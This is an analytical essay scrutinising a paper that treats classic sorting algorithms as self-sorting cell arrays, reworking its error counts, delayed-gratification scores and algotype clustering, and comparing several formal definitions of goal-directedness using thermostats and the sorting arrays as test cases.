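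| Movable frozen cells | Bubble, most errors possible | Bubble, reported average | Selection, most errors possible | Selection, reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.64 | 3 | 13.24 |

An average can't be higher than the maximum, so either some runs stopped before the cells had finished, or the cells interfered with one another because they were running at the same time, or the program did not follow the printed rules exactly. The paper's claim that the cell-view versions tolerate errors better than the traditional ones may still be right, since the cell-view versions made fewer errors in every comparison. The claim is also plausible for bubble sort with movable frozen cells, because a working cell on either side can make a swap that its frozen neighbour does not. But until someone explains the excess errors, the results for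 movable cells are weaker evidence than those for immovable ones.

### A retreat on one measure

The paper's main evidence for getting round obstacles is the delayed-gratification score. The authors saw that a score above zero would not be enough, because a marker wandering at random also moves away from its goal some of the time. They therefore tested whether arrays retreat more when more cells are broken. For two of the cell-view sorts, they did:

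| Frozen cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Selection sort had the highest scores of the three but no clear trend. Scores for bubble and insertion sort rose with the number of frozen cells, and the authors conclude from this that both algorithms retreat "in a context-sensitive manner". But most of the effect is present even with no frozen cells, when bubble sort scores about two-thirds of what it does with three, and insertion sort more than nine-tenths.

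The traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same upward trend. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a pseudonymous forum poster, vladiim, argues that once each number acts for itself, the experiment is no longer about the original algorithm. That objection may apply to other results, but delayed gratification did not depend on the rewriting. Cell-view bubble sort scored 0.16 higher than the traditional version, insertion sort scored about the same in both versions, and cell-view selection sort scored 2.77 lower.

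A more serious problem is what counts as a retreat. Here is how bubble cells might sort the array 3, 4, 1, 2, with none of them frozen:

| Array | Sortedness | Pairs out of order | Total distance from final places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 75% | 4 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 75% | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

At the start, only the 4 and the 1 are neighbours in the wrong order, so the first move must swap them. This lowers sortedness from 75% to 50%. If a pause doesn't count as ending a rise, sortedness then rises by 50 points after a fall of 25, which scores 1 for delayed gratification. The number of out-of-order pairs and the total distance of the numbers from their final places both fall at every step.

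The number of out-of-order pairs will fall like this in every run of bubble or insertion sort, because both rules allow only swaps between neighbours that are out of order, and each such swap removes exactly one out-of-order pair. Frozen cells can prevent swaps, but they can't make a swap increase the number. *XiSort* (2025), a preprint on an unrelated sorting method, calls this number a natural basis for measuring sortedness. For bubble and insertion sort, a stronger reason to use it is that it equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to sort the array. By this measure, the arrays never get further from sorted order, with or without broken cells. They are more like James's magnets than his person at the wall, because every swap reduces this number and the array stops when no available swap can reduce it further.

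Sortedness is a reasonable measure. In a developing body, it may matter a great deal whether each organ has the right neighbour. The dip in sortedness is also a real regularity in the trajectory, and someone who had only read the code might not expect it. But the dip doesn't show a retreat from the goal, because sortedness doesn't measure distance from the goal. In the array 3, 4, 1, 2, for example, three of the four cells count as in order, yet no number is in its final place.

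The paper suggests that the arrays may benefit from having rules that never check whether sortedness is improving, since a program that checked might not allow the backward steps. A program that refused every swap that lowered sortedness would indeed get stuck at 3, 4, 1, 2. But no cell in that array is broken, so the backward step is part of ordinary sorting and not a way round an obstacle. A program that monitored the number of out-of-order pairs instead would never need to refuse a swap.

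### Selection sort checked separately

Selection cells swap over long distances, so the argument about neighbours does not cover them, but the number of out-of-order pairs still falls at every swap. A cell's target is never to its right, because the target starts at the left end and stops when it reaches the cell. Every swap therefore moves a smaller number left and a larger one right. This puts the two in order and can't increase the total number of out-of-order pairs they form with the numbers in between.

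But for selection cells, the number of out-of-order pairs isn't the number of moves left, because one long swap can remove many such pairs. If any two cells may swap, the array 3, 2, 1 is one swap from being sorted. If the 2 acts first and swaps with the 3, the array becomes 2, 3, 1, which is two swaps from being sorted. So selection sort does retreat when distance from sorted order is counted in swaps.

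The selection cells also retreat very often. Every swap of two cells raises or lowers the minimum number of swaps still needed by exactly one. A random array of 100 numbers needs about 94.8 swaps on average, and the selection cells took 1,095.5. So in an average run with no frozen cells, about 595 swaps brought the array closer to being sorted and about 500 took it further away. This happens because every cell starts by heading for the left end, so cells keep displacing one another from places where none of them will stay.

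The paper's own example of going round a frozen cell is also one of long-distance swapping. A cell with the number 3 cannot swap into the third position, so it takes the fourth instead. Sortedness drops, and recovers when the 5 and the 6 swap. An array that fits this description is 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3, with the 4 immovable:

| Array | Sortedness | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 83% | 3 |
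| 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 67% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 83% | 1 |

Here the obstacle does cause the dip. If the 4 could move, the 3 would take its place and sortedness would stay at 83%. This is the best case for the authors' interpretation, but their formula gives it a score of zero because sortedness only returns to its level before the dip. Selection is also the only rule for which the score showed no clear trend as the number of frozen cells increased.

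### Whose turn it is

The paper treats the retreats as especially significant because its algorithms are deterministic. Programs commonly escape dead ends by making random moves, and these rules contain none. But each cell ran in its own thread, a strand of a program that runs alongside others. The computer's scheduling determines which thread acts next, and that order can differ between runs. The whole array can therefore follow different paths even though each cell's rule is deterministic.

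The order of the swaps can change the delayed-gratification score. If the 4 and the 3 swap first in the array 4, 3, 2, 1, it becomes 3, 4, 2, 1. If the 4 then keeps moving right, as in a traditional bubble sort, sortedness over the whole run goes 25, 50, 50, 50, 75, 75, 100% and never falls. If the 2 and the 1 swap next instead, the array becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, and sortedness goes 25, 50, 75, 50, 75, 75, 100%. Both runs start from the same array, follow the same rules and take six swaps, but only the second shows delayed gratification. This may be why cell-view bubble sort scored higher than the traditional version, in which the order is fixed.

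A simple remedy would be to replace the threads with a pseudorandom number generator that picks which cell acts next, and to record its seed. Anyone could then repeat a run exactly, or rerun the same starting array with the cells acting in many different orders to see how much of the score comes from timing.

### What a null model would have to show

The experiment compared arrays with more and fewer frozen cells but did not include a null model without the ability to get round obstacles. The right null model depends on the kind of frozen cell, and the paper does not specify which kind it used to measure delayed gratification. The example with the 3 suggests the cells were immovable, since a movable one would have given way.

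If the broken cells were immovable, the null model for bubble sort is a row of shorter, undamaged arrays. Three immovable cells leave up to four stretches, with 97 working cells in total. Each stretch behaves exactly as it would if the array ended at the immovable cell. Undamaged arrays of the same lengths, with fixed numbers between them, would therefore produce the same scores, so no one needs to run the comparison. No cell ever gets past an obstacle, so the increase from 0.24 to 0.37 could then only come from sorting several short stretches and scoring them together.

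If the frozen cells were movable, freezing one cell leaves the bubble array with the same possible swaps as before, because its neighbours can still start every swap it would have started. Only the timing changes, since only the neighbour can now start a swap that either cell could have started before. The null model here is an undamaged array in which swaps involving one chosen cell happen less often. If that array's score also rose from 0.24 to about 0.29, the increase would be due to timing. With two or three frozen cells, some swaps also become impossible, because frozen cells that end up next to each other cannot swap.

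Selection sort is the most interesting case because its cells do get past immovable obstacles. A suitable null model is a version in which a blocked cell keeps trying for the same place. In that version, if the frozen cell's number is too large for its position, all the smaller numbers that belong to the right of it would be stuck, about 34 cells on average. The actual selection array had one error on average, with all its working cells in order. The final errors, rather than the delayed-gratification score, are therefore good evidence that selection sort can sort past a broken cell.

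It is less clear that nobody specified this ability. The paper states that its algorithms contained no explicit steps for a cell that fails to obey. But the printed selection rule advances a cell's target only when the number there is smaller than the cell's own, so a cell blocked by a larger frozen number would behave like the null model. The program must therefore do something more than the printed rule. The detour is a by-product of a general rule if the program advances the target after any failed attempt to swap, but someone wrote it into the code if the program checks whether the cell at the target is frozen.

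The insertion rule raises the same question. Taken literally, it makes every cell wait until all the cells to its left are in order. If an immovable frozen cell is out of order, the cells to its right never move, and a single such cell would leave more than 20 errors on average. In the paper, bubble sort had the most errors of the three, with 1.91, so the insertion program must use a looser test than the printed one. Whether insertion sort's tolerance of damage was also unspecified depends on whether that test makes an exception for frozen cells.

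## Sorting arrays with mixed rules: clustering that nobody wrote

In cell-view sorting, cells in the same array can follow different rules. In a further experiment in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin mixed cells with different sorting rules in one array, much as embryologists make chimeras, animals whose cells come from two sources. They call a cell's sorting rule its *algotype*. Each of the 100 cells received an algotype at random, regardless of the cell's number, and kept it for the whole run. None of the rules includes a step that reads the algotype of the cell or its neighbours.

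The mixed arrays still sorted themselves. Partway through, cells with the same algotype were next to each other more often than before or after the run. The program contains no code for this clustering, which the authors call "a most unexpected behavior".

### Why every mixture sorts

The first of these results has a short proof, provided that all the cells sort in the same direction and no number occurs twice. Find the leftmost place where a number has a smaller one immediately to its right. If the smaller number belongs to a bubble cell, it can swap with its larger neighbour. An insertion cell can too, because everything to its left is in order. If it belongs to a selection cell, its target moves right past smaller numbers until it reaches a larger one that the cell can swap with, and there is at least one larger number on the cell's left. So an unsorted array always has a possible move.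 Every swap also reduces the number of out-of-order pairs, so the swapping has to end, and it can only end with a sorted array.

The mixture of bubble and insertion cells took 2,476 swaps on average, about the same as either rule alone. Bubble and selection together took 1,741, and insertion and selection took 1,535. The paper concludes that a mixture is about as efficient as the average of its two components. This is roughly true for bubble and selection, where the average for the two rules alone is 1,772, but the mixture of insertion and selection took 14% fewer swaps than the corresponding average of 1,789.

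### Counting neighbours of the same kind

The paper measures clustering with the *aggregation value*:

*A* = (number of cells with the same algotype as the cell immediately to their left) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of cells. In a row of six cells with the algotypes bubble, bubble, selection, bubble, selection, selection, only the second and the last match their left neighbour, so *A* = 2/6, or 0.33. (The paper's wording describes a stricter measure, the share of cells whose neighbours are all of their own kind. A random mixture of two algotypes would score about 0.25 on that, so the reported starting values of 0.5 fit the formula and not the wording.)

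With two equally likely algotypes, a cell matches its left neighbour half the time. The first of the 100 cells has no left neighbour, so the expected value at the start is 99/2 divided by 100, or 0.495. The expected value at the end is the same, because cells are sorted by their numbers, which are unrelated to their algotypes, so the algotypes are still in random order. Any clustering that appears during sorting must therefore disappear by the end, whatever causes it.

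The paper also reports a peak of 0.62 for a mixture of all three algotypes. With three equally likely algotypes, the starting value should be about 0.33, but the paper gives 0.5 in all cases, so it is unclear what the 0.62 should be compared with.

### Peaks that chance produces

An aggregation value above 0.5 can easily arise by chance. For a row of 100 random algotypes, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so roughly one random row in six scores 0.55 or more. A run also passes through well over a thousand arrangements, and the reported peak is the highest score among them. The highest of ten unrelated random rows averages about 0.57, and the highest of fifty about 0.61. Successive arrangements in a run are closely related, since they differ by one swap, but the order changes enough over a whole run for a high score to have many opportunities to occur by chance.

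Zhang, Goldstein and Levin therefore ran a null model as a control. They gave the cells two different labels but the same rule, so that the labels could not affect anything. They did this 100 times for each pair of labels:

| Mixture | Peak, different rules | Peak, same rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
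| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

So most of the apparent rise from 0.5 to 0.65 in the bubble-insertion mixture also occurs when the labels do nothing. The remaining differences are too large to be sampling error. With 100 runs on each side and a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs, the standard error of a difference is about 0.007, and the smallest difference is more than five times that.

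But the controls differ from one another by up to 0.08, which is larger than two of the three effects. Labels that do nothing should give different peaks only if the runs reshuffle the cells by different amounts. The paper does not specify which rule the cells in each control followed, so we can't tell whether the controls reshuffled their cells as much as the mixtures did. If 0.65 were the right baseline for all three mixtures, the effect for bubble and insertion would disappear.

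The size of the effects also depends on how the peaks were calculated. If we average many control runs moment by moment, the curve stays close to 0.495, so a control peak of 0.61 must come from taking the highest value in each run separately. If the peaks for the real mixtures come from an averaged curve instead, their proper baseline is 0.495, and the effects are two to four times as large as in the table.

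A better control would give every cell in the mixed runs a second random label that no rule uses, then calculate the aggregation value for both the real algotypes and the dummy labels in the same run. Both values would reflect exactly the same swaps, so any systematic difference between them must come from the algotypes. The paper's Python code is online, so this would be a small job. The unaffiliated web demonstration *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* also has a mode for mixed arrays, but its two kinds of cell are labelled "ascending" and "descending", so it does not repeat this comparison.

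### How slow cells end up together

The paper's first hypothesis was that cells with a more efficient algotype reach their places first and form clusters, which break up when the other cells catch up. Runners could group in this way without knowing each other's speed. Suppose they line up at random, run a long race and then sit down in numbered seats. They are mixed at the start, grouped by speed during the race and mixed again in their seats.

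A small array shows the same effect in sorting. All six cells follow the bubble rule, but three are slow (s) and three are fast (f). For simplicity, a slow cell starts a swap only when no fast cell can. The algotypes alternate both at the start and in the sorted array, so no cell begins or ends next to one of its own kind.

| Swap started by | Array afterwards | Neighbouring pairs of the same kind |
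|---|---|---|
| start | 5s 2f 3s 6f 1s 4f | 0 |
| 2, fast | 2f 5s 3s 6f 1s 4f | 1 |
| 6, fast | 2f 5s 3s 1s 6f 4f | 3 |
| 4, fast | 2f 5s 3s 1s 4f 6f | 3 |
| 3, slow | 2f 3s 5s 1s 4f 6f | 3 |
| 1, slow | 2f 3s 1s 5s 4f 6f | 3 |
| 4, fast | 2f 3s 1s 4f 5s 6f | 1 |
| 1, slow | 2f 1s 3s 4f 5s 6f | 1 |
| 2, fast | 1s 2f 3s 4f 5s 6f | 0 |

After three swaps, the fast cells have no swaps left to make, and the three slow cells are side by side because they are out of order with one another. To stay between the 5 and the 3, a fast cell would need a number larger than 5 and smaller than 3, which is impossible. The fast cells therefore move out from between out-of-order slow cells, and the slow cells end up next to each other.

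In a long random array, about half the pairs of successive slow cells are out of order and end up side by side in this way. About half would also be neighbours by chance alone, so any clustering beyond chance must come from pairs that are already in order. A fast cell can stay between a slow 40 and a slow 43 only if its number is 41 or 42, so such narrow gaps will often be empty. Measuring how much this adds in an array of 100 cells would take a simulation.

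The mixture of bubble and insertion cells resembles this example. An insertion cell can't start a swap until everything to its left is in order, while a bubble cell can start one immediately and can move insertion cells out of its way. Insertion cells far from the left end are therefore slow for most of the run. The paper treats the two rules as about equally efficient because they need about the same number of swaps, but waiting doesn't change that number. A difference in speed could so explain the modest early clustering in this mixture, which peaked 21% of the way through the run.

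Every selection cell starts with the left end of the array as its target. When a selection cell starts a swap, it always moves left and the other cell moves right, often over a long distance. If the other cell is also a selection cell, the pattern of algotypes stays the same. Otherwise, the swap moves a selection cell left and a different type of cell right. Selection cells should therefore collect on the left early in the run, with the bubble or insertion cells on the right, until the slower cells with small numbers work their way back. This is easy to check by recording the average position of the selection cells. The paper reports only the aggregation value, which does not depend on where the clusters are in the array.

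### When numbers occur more than once

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin tested their hypothesis using the numbers 1 to 10, each held by ten cells. Sorting doesn't depend on the order of equal numbers, such as the ten 5s, so clusters within a block of equal numbers can survive to the end. They did survive in the two mixtures that included selection cells, where the final aggregation value averaged 0.65 for bubble and selection and 0.70 for selection and insertion.

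The final value of 0.65 is the best evidence for clustering in the paper, because it was measured at the end of every run rather than at a chosen peak. If the labels did nothing, the average at any fixed moment would be 0.495, with a standard error of about 0.005 over 100 runs. The result is some 30 standard errors higher.

The paper is less reliable when it compares these results with the earlier ones. It describes both final values as higher than the peaks with 100 different numbers, but the bubble-selection mixture had peaked at 0.72. It also says that, with repeated numbers, this mixture reached its maximum of 0.69 at the end of the run, where the average was 0.65. Both figures can be right if 0.69 is the average of the highest values in each run. If the other peaks were calculated the same way, the smaller effects in the table of controls are correct.

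Efficiency could explain these results, according to the paper. The clusters lasted in the two mixtures whose rules need different numbers of swaps, and in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, the aggregation value peaked 13% of the way through sorting.

The same pattern also follows from the rules for another reason. Bubble and insertion cells swap only with neighbours that are out of order, and equal numbers are never out of order, so in a mixture of these two kinds equal numbers can never pass each other. The ten 5s finish in the order they started, with their algotypes in random order, and the final aggregation value must average about 0.495 however different the speeds are. Only selection cells, which swap over long distances, can carry a number past its equals. Differences in speed alone can therefore produce temporary clusters but not lasting ones. An array of fast and slow bubble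 cells with repeated numbers would cluster during the run and finish at chance level.

The lasting clusters probably come from the way selection cells move left. A selection cell with a 5 can jump over other 5s to reach its place, while a bubble cell with a 5 moves one step at a time, arrives later and stops behind it. If this happened every time, each block of equal numbers would have its selection cells on the left and its other cells on the right. The two kinds would then meet at ten borders inside blocks and nine between blocks, leaving 80 matching pairs of neighbours and an aggregation value of 0.80. The reported values of 0.65 and 0.70 are about half and two-thirds of the way from chance to 0.80.

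### Cells that sort in opposite directions

The last mixtures combined cells that sort into increasing order with cells that sort into decreasing order. All of them began with a sortedness of about 50%, where 100% would mean complete success for the increasing cells:

| Increasing order | Decreasing order | Final sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.7% |
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
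| Insertion | Selection | 38.3% |

Bubble cells did better than either opponent, and selection cells did better than insertion cells. Insertion cells were likely to do badly, because an insertion cell can start a swap only when everything to its left is in the order it requires, and its opponents keep disturbing that order. Bubble's narrower win over selection is harder to infer from the rules. When those two were mixed, sortedness fell sharply, recovered to about 48%, and then fell again.

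The paper describes the outcome as an equilibrium in which the overall mix stays the same although individual cells may still move. Two cells are enough to show how. Suppose the array starts with a 1 in an increasing bubble cell, followed by a 2 in a decreasing insertion cell. The insertion cell moves left because its number is larger, and then the bubble cell moves left because its number is smaller. Unless other cells interfere, the two will keep swapping places forever.

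### Affinity, free lunches and a different program

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin write that cells with the same algotype "act as though they have a strong affinity for each other". They distinguish the array's explicit goal of sorting from emergent goals that nobody wrote. By "goal" they mean only an end that a system can often still reach when something gets in its way. They suggest that the clustering aims for a specific value, such as 0.69.

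Levin has since given such results a much larger role. His *Ingressing Minds* (2026) proposes that patterns from a non-physical space shape physical things, and that both machines and living beings get "free lunches" from them. He places these patterns on a spectrum from mathematical truths to kinds of minds. In *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), a post on his own site, he writes that he has thought about the shortcomings of physicalism for about 40 years and began to discuss them publicly only in 2025, because the ideas can now drive research programmes. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) calls the theory provocative.

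Drawing on Brett Hall's criticism of the sorting claims on the podcast TokCast, vladiim objects that independent cells no longer run the original algorithm. That objection was weak against delayed gratification, but it clearly applies to the clustering. An ordinary bubble sort has one procedure and no algotypes, so nothing in it could cluster, and the paper describes mixed arrays as impossible in the classic version. The clustering therefore belongs to a new program written for the paper, not to the programs students have used for decades, although the abstract presents the results as discoveries about "simple, familiar algorithms". But the new program's rules do not mention clustering either, so the behaviour is still unspecified.

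The other objection is that Conway's Game of Life and Wolfram's work showed long ago that simple local rules produce complex patterns. In vladiim's words, "of course" cells with different strategies will separate. A version of this complaint is common enough that *Frequently Asked Questions*, on Levin's laboratory site, includes the question of whether his examples of flexible development are "just complexity and emergence". The sorting paper answers that its aim is to find not only complex patterns but behaviour that experimenters can test by intervening, as they would with an animal, and it describes this behaviour as showing the beginnings of agency.

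Different strategies don't always separate, since clustering between bubble and insertion cells with repeated numbers must end at chance level. But the paper goes too far in claiming that nobody could predict the clustering because no cell reads an algotype. Cells of different kinds move differently, so a cell's kind can affect where it is without any cell detecting it. Using the argument about equal numbers, a reader can predict from the printed rules, without running the program, which mixtures can stay clustered.

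Such derivations don't count against Levin's later theory, because he includes mathematical truths among the patterns that shape physical things. This also means the clustering is not evidence for the theory, since someone who accepts only the rules and ordinary mathematics would expect the same results.

The paper also gives a practical reason for speaking of goals. If we treat a capable system as a dumb machine, we may predict and control it badly, and if we credit a simple system with too much agency, we waste effort. The paper concludes that estimates of agency should be accurate, not merely low. By that standard, talk of affinity should help people predict what a mixed array will do in a new case.

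One such case is an array of 50 numbers that each occur twice, with a random mixture of bubble and selection cells. If cells of the same kind tend to stay together, the final aggregation value should be above the 0.5 expected by chance, as it was with ten copies of each number. If selection cells merely end up to the left of bubble cells with the same number, the value should be below 0.5. In the extreme case, a quarter of the pairs would be two selection cells, a quarter two bubble cells, and half a selection cell followed by a bubble cell. Half of the pairs would then match, but only three-eighths of the borders between pairs would have the same kind of cell on both sides, giving an aggregation value of about 0.43.

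## When a pattern in behaviour counts as a goal

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin count any end that a system can often reach despite obstacles as a goal, so they can describe clustering as an emergent goal. Other researchers use stricter definitions, which conflict even on whether a thermostat has a goal.

### Feedback from the goal

One of the oldest definitions comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards some final condition. The paper admits that this is vague and adds that purposeful behaviour requires *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the system's behaviour so as to reduce that gap. A torpedo that steers towards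 its target has negative feedback. A clock does not, because its movement has no final condition to work towards, even though someone designed it for a purpose. The definition also excludes a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, because Rosenblueth and colleagues look for purpose only in systems that supply the energy for their own behaviour, and the marble gets its energy from whoever lifted it.

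The thermostat passes the test easily. When someone opens a window on a cold day, the room cools, the heater stays on longer, and the temperature returns to the dial setting if the heater is strong enough. This also fits William James's idea of reaching the same end by different means.

We can try the same thing with clustering in a sorted array with repeated numbers, where the selection cells in the block of 5s are on the left and the bubble cells are on the right. If we exchange a selection cell from the middle of its cluster with a bubble cell from the middle of the bubble cluster, both clusters have a gap. The numbers are still in order, so no cell has a swap to make, and the mixed array doesn't repair its clusters. Bubble cells do correct errors in the order of the numbers, so if we exchange a 2 and a 9 in a sorted array of bubble cells, they put the numbers back in order.

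Each of Zhang, Goldstein and Levin's bubble cells compares its number with its neighbour's before each swap and stops when the two are in order, which is a small amount of negative feedback. The researchers describe their cells' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no cell checks whether its moves have had the desired effect. This description understates the feedback in sorting, but it is accurate for clustering, since no rule uses any measure of how clustered the cells are.

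### Goals as an aid to prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the *physical stance*, in which we predict what a thing will do from its construction and the laws of physics, from the *intentional stance*, in which we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

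In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of several systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. The intentional stance, which explains behaviour by goals, works much better for the neural network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is on what they call a "knife edge", because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is colder than the dial setting", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room close to the dial setting".

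Levin's version replaces the philosopher's judgement with experiments. The sorting paper recommends an "empirical stance", in which researchers use the methods of behavioural science to find out how much cognition a system has instead of deciding beforehand. A claim about a goal is then a hypothesis about how to predict and control the system, and it can turn out to be wrong.

The hypothesis for the clustering is that cells like to be near their own kind. It would be somewhat useful to someone who had never seen the code, because it correctly predicts that cells of the same kind will be neighbours unusually often partway through a run. But it also suggests that the cells will repair a broken cluster and that bubble and insertion cells will stay clustered when numbers repeat, whereas the printed rules imply that neither happens.

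### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The observer considers two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations and four possible moves, so there are about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> such tables. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

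*P*(agent) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

where *M*<sub>agent</sub> is the average probability that the agent explanations give to the observed path, and *M*<sub>device</sub> is the same for the device explanations.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, a device explained the path far better. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. An agent that could not switch balloons explained this path much worse than a device did, but an agent that could switch explained it far better than either. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer has thought of, and Orseau and colleagues accept this by calling their definition relative.

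The calculation also has no option for "neither". After 100 random moves, it gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. But a fair four-sided die would produce that path with a probability of 1 in 4<sup>100</sup>, about 20 times the probability from the device explanations, so a null model would have helped here too.

Watching the thermostat for longer makes no difference, because the two descriptions predict exactly the same switching. The result depends only on how plausible the observer found each one at the start. In the mixed arrays, the printed rules determine which swaps are possible at every moment. An observer who assumed a desire for similar neighbours would expect many swaps that never happen and could not explain the swaps that break up clusters, so the device explanation is much better.

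### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision with *k* options, it is

MEG = max<sub>*β*</sub> average of [ln *p*<sub>*β*</sub>(choice) − ln(1/*k*)]

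Here *p*<sub>*β*</sub>(choice) is the probability, under a model of a goal-seeker, of the choice the system actually makes. The modelled goal-seeker chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*βu*</sup>, where *u* is how well the option serves the goal on average. If *β* is 0, it chooses at random, and if *β* is very large, it almost always takes the best option. We use the value of *β* that best predicts the system's choices, so that a clumsy goal-seeker can still get a positive score. This model is the most random one that achieves a given level of success, so we assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of skill.

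MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because *β* can be negative. The researchers defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either.

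The same numbers apply to a thermostat. One that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision, and a faulty one that is right four times out of five scores 0.19. But these scores hold only if the goal includes the dial setting. Suppose the room is at 19.5 degrees and the dial is at 18 half the time and at 21 the other half, so the heater is on half the time. If we test the goal "a warmer room", we can't predict the heater better than a coin toss, so the score is 0. The goal "a room close to the dial setting" scores 0.69.

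We can also calculate a score for clustering at the start of a run, although this calculation is not in either paper. Suppose the goal of a bubble cell, paired with its right-hand neighbour, is to have more neighbouring cells of the same algotype. Whether the bubble cell makes a swap depends only on which number is larger, and the numbers are initially unrelated to the algotypes. Knowing that a swap would bring cells of the same algotype together therefore doesn't help us predict it, and the score is 0. For the goal of putting the two numbers in order, the score is 0.69. Later in the run, the numbers and algotypes become related, so the score for clustering might rise above 0, but we would need a simulation to find out.

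MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on a small grid with a cliff and a random wind. The score fell as the simulated walker's moves became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the walker still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They argue that looking at what a system does is not enough to identify an agent. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

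In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore leads to cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice.

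A further experiment tests whether the mouse's position is a goal in itself or only a means of getting cheese. We make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means.

To apply this test to the thermostat, we can rewire the heater so that it cools the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the heater on, which makes the room colder still, so the heater stays on. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. It does respond when someone turns the dial, but only by following the same fixed rule. However, if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training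 an AI system by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the trained system once training has stopped.

To apply the causal test to clustering, we need to change how swaps affect the clusters. Suppose an extra routine separated cells of the same kind after every swap. The cells would have different neighbours, but each would go on applying the same rule to them. Clustering caused by differences in speed therefore fails the test, however regularly it occurs, because the clusters don't influence the rules. The numbers and speeds determine the swaps, and slow cells end up side by side because the fast cells have already moved out from between them.

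Including the design process doesn't help either. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin wrote the rules to sort numbers and found the clustering afterwards. They would presumably have written the same rules even if the swaps had scattered similar cells, but they would have changed rules that failed to sort. If someone now chose these rules because they produce clusters, the same code and its new designer would together count as an agent that aims at clustering. The verdict would then depend on the code's history as well as on what it does.

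| Test | Thermostat | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Does feedback correct departures from the end? | Yes | No |
| Does assuming a goal help us predict? | About as well as the switching rule | Roughly, with some wrong predictions |
| Agent or device? | Undecided | Device |
| Goal-directedness per decision, from 0 to 0.69 | 0.69, if the goal includes the dial | 0 at the start of a run |
| Causal test of the system alone | Not an agent | Not an agent |
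| Causal test including the designers | Agent | Not an agent for this goal |

The main disagreement about the thermostat comes from testing it with two kinds of disturbance. The thermostat can still keep the room warm when someone opens a window, because the heater affects the room as it did before. It fails when someone rewires the heater so that switching it on has a different effect. Someone who wants to know whether the room will stay warm tonight needs the first test, but someone about to install the thermostat in an unfamiliar building may need the second.

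### The cost of missing a goal

Scientists often follow Morgan's Canon, the principle that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one will do. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* argues that this habit leads to lost opportunities in engineering and medicine and to "serious ethical lapses". In one of its examples, experimenters transplanted a tail to an animal's flank, where it gradually turned into a limb, the structure that suits its new position. A biologist who assumed that tissue only carries out fixed local steps would have had little reason to expect this, or to look for ways of using it to repair injuries.

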